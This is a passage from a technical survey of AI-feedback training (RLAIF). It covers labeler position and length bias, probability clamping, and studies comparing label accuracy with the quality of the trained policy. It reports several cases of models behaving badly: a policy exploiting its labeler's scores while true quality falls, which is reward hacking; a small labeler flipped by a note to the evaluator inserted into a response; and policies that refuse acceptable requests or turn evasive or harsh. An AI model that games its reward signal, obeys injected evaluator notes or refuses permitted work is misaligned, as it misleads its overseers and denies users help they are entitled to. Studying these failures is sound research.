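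Even if g is 50%, low accuracy may cause inconsistency rather than result from it. A labeler that can barely tell two summaries apart will choose based on their position, so the pairs on which XS stayed consistent were probably the easy ones. S reached its 80% on a set that included many harder pairs.

### Position bias in newer labelers

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position bias is generally worse in models below 32B parameters and that both larger size and longer reasoning reduce it. According to the paper, the common precaution of spreading correct answers evenly across the slots in the prompt's examples may make the bias worse in models below 1T parameters.

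Larger models do not always have lower same-slot rates, however. On summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model several times larger. Models also differ in how strongly they prefer one slot. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times on 794 summary pairs and the first slot both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second slot both times on 68 pairs and the first on 38.

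A labeler's choices can also depend on the order of the options even when it doesn't favor one slot overall. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested models that choose among images. A 4B model chose the first slot 48% of the time, compared with the 28% expected if it favored no slot. An 8B model chose the first slot 27% of the time, but its choice still changed with the order on 43% of prompts.

Some studies report only the average preference for a slot. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), for example, measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%, and found differences ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. A low figure does not prove that a labeler gives the same answer in both orders. Someone choosing a labeler should therefore ask for the same-slot rate, which Cao and colleagues and Subramanian also found to differ greatly among models.

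### Confidence and clamping

A labeler is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the labels that give the chosen response a 70% probability should be correct. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities they read directly from their 52B labeler were fairly well calibrated. Training on these soft labels worked much better than training on hard labels.

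Written reasoning made the labeler's probabilities too extreme. The labeler usually ends its explanation by naming the response it judges better, then gives that response a probability near 100%, even if the explanation is wrong. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, raising any below 40% to 40% and lowering any above 60% to 60%.

Clamping never changes which response has the higher probability, so label accuracy stays the same. It does change the score gap that the reward model learns. A label of 99% corresponds to a gap of about 4.6, a label of 80% to 1.4 and a label of 60% to 0.4. Clamping labels to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues judged these improvements by reading outputs and gave no measurements.

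Clamped labels are not well calibrated either. If a labeler is right 80% of the time, its labels should average 80%, not 60%. The benefit of clamping therefore probably comes from the smaller score gaps. Clamping also gives confident and uncertain choices similar labels. Asking about each pair in both orders restores some of the difference, because a pair's label ends up near 50% if the labeler's choice changes with the order.

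In newer models, reasoning does not always harm calibration. Subramanian measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Models such as GPT-5.6 output their confidence as a probability in text. The gap was 7.5 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 3.8 points with it. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning was the most accurate labeler on JudgeBench but had a gap of 8.7 points. The best decision model, Jev, had a gap of 1.9 points.

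Good calibration can save money, because low confidence then identifies the pairs that need a stronger labeler. On LLMBar, Subramanian had a cheap decision model label every pair, then sent the 17% with the lowest confidence to Opus. The combination scored 91.7%, the same as Opus alone. On JudgeBench, the combination scored about 3 points below Opus alone, even with 41% of pairs sent to Opus.

### Which biases shrink with size

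*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 biases on pairs of responses with human labels. For most biases, the researchers edited the worse response to add an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or invented citations, and removed that feature from the better response. They then measured how many of an AI labeler's correct choices became wrong.

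This test covered Qwen2.5 labelers from 0.5B to 14B. Accuracy rose with size, with or without the added attractions. The share of choices that became wrong when the attractions were added fell noticeably with size among labelers that write out a judgment, and was low at every size among those that output only a score. All of these labelers had been trained against the same biases, so the trend may differ in models without that training. The results by size also combine all 12 biases, so they do not show which ones shrink fastest.

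Results for other labelers show which biases persist. The table gives the percentage of correct choices that became wrong.

| Labeler | Length | Formatting | Position | Citations | Specific details | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
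| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

Citations and specific details mostly don't mislead the stronger models, but length and formatting still do. These percentages overstate the harm, because some choices also changed from wrong to right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points, while Qwen3-8B's fell by 10.

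Training can reduce bias without a larger model. Zhou and colleagues cut the overall rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%, below that of every model in the table except Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the trained labeler scored 72.1% on the original pairs and 77.4% on the rewritten ones, and an unbiased labeler should do equally well on both. The trained labeler may have learned to distrust confident or well-formatted responses. That helps on a test where the worse response usually has those features, but would hurt where good responses have them too.

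Length bias remains in 2026 models. On RM-Bench, GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11 points when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, and most of the decision models that Subramanian tested lost 15 to 33 points. Small models can also be easy to manipulate. Adding a note to the evaluator at the end of the worse response reversed 77% of Qwen3.5-4B's correct choices, but at most 2.3% of the stronger text-writing models' correct choices.

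### Preference for a model's own output

A labeler might also favor text that it wrote itself. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write flawed responses for their training data and then judge whether each was still worse than the good response. To check for self-preference, they repeated the judging with Qwen3-235B, a model from another family, and the two models agreed on 83.7% of cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that any self-preference had little practical effect. The agreement rate is weak evidence for that, because it does not show whether GPT-4o favored its own text in the other 16.3%.

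The effect of a labeler's preference for its own writing on RLAIF would depend on where the responses come from. When both come from the same policy, as in Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, neither has an automatic advantage, though the labeler can still favor the one that sounds more like its own writing. The risk is greater when a dataset mixes responses from people and several models, or when a developer uses the labeler to compare its own model with a competitor's.

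## Whether more accurate labels train better models

Label accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the policy trained on the labels. Google trained policies on labels whose accuracy differed by 15 percentage points, and the policies were nearly equal in quality. In a 2026 study, labels from the more accurate labelers produced worse policies in seven of eight settings.

### Anthropic's harmlessness result

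Bai and colleagues trained policies with a reward model that learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from an AI labeler's choices. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and picked the better response at each turn. They rated the policies trained with AI labels as more harmless than those trained only on human labels, and nearly as helpful.

This does not show that AI labels are better than human ones, because other things differed too. Anthropic had already fine-tuned the RLAIF policies on responses that a model had revised to be less harmful, while the RLHF policies started from a pretrained model. Anthropic had also changed its instructions to raters, and for this test it told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. The older human harmlessness labels often favored evasion, so the RLHF policy had probably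 learned to be evasive, which the new raters marked down.

Too much training also made some RLAIF policies overly harsh or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. A test of label accuracy can't reveal these problems, because they appear only when a policy optimizes against the reward model.

### Google's direct comparison

Lee and colleagues came closer to changing only the source of the labels. They used PaLM 2 L as the labeler and the much smaller PaLM 2 XS for both the policy and the reward model. The table shows how often human raters preferred the first policy to the second.

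| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over supervised baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over supervised baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately and rated 88% of RLAIF responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

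The length correction matters most for summaries. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, RLHF summaries 161, and baseline summaries 132, and raters often favor longer text. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. This removed more than half of RLAIF's lead over the baseline. The correction may be too large if longer summaries won because they covered more of the post.

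RLAIF matched RLHF even though its reward models were less accurate. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human choices 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. The figures were 67.8% against 76.0% on helpfulness and 69.7% against 72.1% on harmlessness. Human labels have an advantage in this test because they come from the same dataset as the held-out choices. A reward model that learns the quirks of that dataset's raters scores higher, but the new raters who judge the policy may not share those quirks.

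The result shows that AI labels were good enough to train this small policy. A stronger policy might benefit more from human labels, and the study could also have missed a small difference. Elsewhere in the study, a three-point difference has a p-value of 0.07, which implies roughly 1,500 ratings per policy. Three people rated each item, so there may have been only about 500 prompts. The margin of error on a 50% win rate would then be between 2.5 and 4.4 points. Combining human and AI labels did not help. The policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

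### Why a much weaker labeler did almost as well

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a labeler the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 XS. Its labels were 15 points less accurate than PaLM 2 L's, but the resulting policy still beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on L's labels (p = 0.07). After correcting for length, both win rates were 59%.

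Another test suggested that small differences in label accuracy matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues used two different prompts to get labels from PaLM 2 L, then trained one policy on labels that were 76.1% accurate and another on labels that were 78.0% accurate. Raters preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. However, that policy's reward model was less accurate than the other's, at 74.2% against 77.9%.

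The two tests conflict partly because they used different comparisons. The 59% comes from a head-to-head test, while the XS and L policies were compared only through the baseline. The Bradley-Terry model gives an expected head-to-head result from two win rates over the same baseline, by subtracting their log-odds:

| First policy against second | Win rates over baseline | Expected head to head | Measured |
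|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate prompt against less accurate | 67%, 63% | 54% | 59% |
| RLHF against RLAIF | 73%, 71% | 52% | 50% |
| RLHF against combined labels | 74%, 71% | 54% | 52% |
| L labels against XS labels | 71%, 68% | 54% | Not tested |

The measured results differ from the expected ones by up to five points, so a head-to-head test of the L and XS policies could plausibly have come out anywhere from about even to 59%.

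The evaluations are also noisy. With L as the labeler and the more accurate prompt, the same recipe beat the baseline 71% of the time in one evaluation and 67% in another, or 59% and 63% after length correction. The four-point difference between evaluations of the same recipe is as large as the gap between the two prompts and larger than the gap between the two labelers. Lee and colleagues caution that comparing two policies isn't enough to determine how much label accuracy matters.

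Training a reward model probably also reduced the difference between the labelers. The gap between L and XS shrank from 15 points in the labels to 8 points in the reward models. The XS labels matched human choices on 62.7% of pairs, but the reward model trained on them reached 66.4%. Position bias probably left many of XS's averaged labels near 50%, so the reward model would have learned mostly from the pairs on which XS was consistent.

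### Scoring responses during training

A developer can also skip the reward model and have the labeler score each new response from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeler gives each, and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

With XS as the labeler, direct RLAIF beat the summary baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after correcting for length. It also beat the policy trained on XS preference labels 60% of the time (56% after correction). How developers used the small labeler therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as replacing it with a large one.

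Direct scoring is likely to help because it avoids the information loss of training a reward model and lets the labeler judge the policy's current responses. A reward model learns from responses written before the policy's training, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. The drawback of direct scoring is that the labeler has to run throughout training, though scores may need fewer labeler calls than comparisons. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that methods using AI scores during training needed three to five times fewer annotations than methods using AI preferences.

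### Larger graders in safety training

In OpenAI's safety experiments, Mu and colleagues also used AI judgments directly as rewards. They combined a grader's true-or-false judgments of each response into a score and added that score to the reward from a model trained on helpfulness. They trained the same medium-sized policy with each of their four graders, whose accuracy ranged from 43.8% to 93.6%.

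As the grader grew, the trained policy stayed about equally safe and made fewer needless refusals. The style of its refusals was good with the smallest and largest graders and worse in between. Mu and colleagues think that small graders mostly rewarded refusal, so the policy learned to refuse well, while mid-sized graders taught it to refuse less often but could not yet teach good style.

A policy can be safe by refusing too many requests, so even a poor grader's labels can train a policy that scores well on safety. Accuracy matters more when the policy must learn which requests to answer. The evaluation may also favor the largest grader, because a grader of that size produced the automated scores for all the policies.

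OpenAI's comparison with human labels shows another limit of accuracy as a measure. Researchers judged 97.3% of responses from a policy trained with the largest grader to be free of unsafe content, and the policy answered 97.0% of acceptable requests. A policy trained on human safety labels produced no responses judged unsafe but answered only 84.7% of acceptable requests. In an earlier run, the human-label policy had refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of examples in which raters ranked a needless refusal low. A policy trained on such a dataset can learn to refuse acceptable requests even if every label is correct.

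### A 125M labeler that matched human feedback

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found almost no effect of labeler size. They fine-tuned a labeler with only 125 million parameters on half of Anthropic's human-labeled dialogue data, then had it label the other half. They trained a 1.3B policy on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to fit preference labels without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the human labels for the same pairs. A separate, learned reward model scored the results:

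| Source of labels | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.63 |
| 125M labeler, fine-tuned | 4.84 |
| 1.3B labeler, fine-tuned | 4.78 |
| 8B labeler, fine-tuned | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 4.52 |

The 125M labeler matched the human choice on just 60.6% of pairs. Its labels worked well anyway because most of its disagreements with humans were about responses of similar quality. On pairs where it agreed with the human, the scoring model rated the chosen response 2.27 points above the rejected one. On the other pairs, the labeler's choice was only 0.36 points worse on average. The average advantage of its chosen responses was therefore

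0.606 × 2.27 − 0.394 × 0.36 ≈ 1.23

The human labels had an average advantage of 1.52. Labels whose accuracy was only 11 points above chance thus preserved about 80% of the difference in quality.

The experiment was also not very sensitive to bad labels. When Tao and Li trained a policy only on pairs where the labeler contradicted the human, its score still rose from about 2.2 before any fine-tuning to 4.01, more than two-thirds of the gain from the full set of labels. Before applying DPO, they fine-tuned the policy to imitate the chosen responses, and imitating either response in a pair probably taught it to behave like an assistant. GPT-4's lower score is weak evidence about the effect of size, because GPT-4 had not been fine-tuned on this dataset's human labels.

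Better labels can still help in this setting. Afzali and colleagues also trained a 1.3B policy on labels from a 125M model and evaluated it with a learned reward model. The policy scored 66.7% when trained on all of the 125M model's labels and 65.7% when trained on human labels. When they kept only the 30% of labels in which the labeler was most confident, the score rose to 70.0%.

### Feedback or imitation

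In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned whether AI feedback caused the gains credited to it. At the time, many open models were first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then trained on GPT-4's preferences. The second stage might have helped only because GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5.

One study fine-tuned several models on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of a set of prompts, then trained them on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. The feedback usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But models fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing, and the results were similar with Claude in both roles. The model that supplied the preferences,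 GPT-4 or Claude, also judged the final models, which should have favored those trained on its preferences.

A simulation in the paper shows how this can happen even with perfect labels. A weak policy chose among 100 possible actions and mostly picked ones near the 40th percentile of quality, while a strong model mostly picked ones near the 80th. Training on labels based on true quality improved the weak policy, but training it to imitate the strong model improved it more. The weak policy rarely chose excellent actions, so there were few to reward.

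A model can also improve without a stronger labeler. Lee and colleagues used direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue with the same model as both labeler and starting policy, and raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time, though longer responses may account for some of that. Sharma and colleagues also limit their claim to instruction following and say that AI feedback may still be useful for other goals, such as safety. Someone choosing a labeler can test whether its preferences improve a policy more than imitating its answers would.

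### More accurate labelers that trained worse policies

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that larger reward models improved results in mathematics by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere. It also found that better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a much larger test on creative writing. They first fine-tuned a 32B model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They used this reference model to label other story pairs, then trained labelers from 0.6B to 14B to reproduce its choices. Some labelers gave only an answer, while others reasoned first. Finally, they trained a separate policy on each labeler's choices, using an online form of DPO in which the labeler compares new pairs of the policy's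 stories throughout training.

The reference model also judged the policies' stories, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings. On this scale, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

Training the labelers made them much more accurate. The accuracy of a 4B reasoning labeler rose from 60.0% to 83.2%, and the peak rating of the policy trained on its labels rose from 542 to 803. Training the 4B answer-only labeler raised its policy's peak rating from 476 to 961.

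Larger labelers generally trained better policies too, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 for a 4B answer-only labeler, 1,513 for an 8B one and 1,630 for a 14B one. These ratings come from a different set of comparisons than the peaks above, so the two can't be compared. Among reasoning labelers, the 8B one trained a slightly better policy than the 14B one.

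Reasoning labelers were more accurate than answer-only labelers at every size, but policies trained with answer-only labelers reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Their peaks were 126 points higher on average across all eight settings, and the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in five. Similarly, a 4B reasoning labeler saved partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version of the same labeler at 82.3%.

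The problem seems to develop as the policy changes. In one run with a 4B reasoning labeler, the labeler's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 late in training, while the reference model's rating of it fell from 803 to 501. The policy had apparently learned to write stories that the labeler rated highly but the reference model did not. The accuracy test used human-written stories, so it could not measure how well the labeler judged the policy's stories.

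Errors also differ in how much they affect training. For a given pair, let Δ be the log-probability margin by which the policy favors the better response, relative to a fixed reference policy. If β is the setting that controls how closely the policy stays to that reference, then reversing the label changes the DPO gradient by

β∇Δ

This quantity varies from pair to pair, so two labelers with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results.

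The evidence for the reversal is too limited to generalize yet. The two kinds of labeler differed in training method as well as in reasoning. The reference model was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have favored policies trained by similar labelers. A different, larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of them (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). No people judged the stories, and a high rating did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line.
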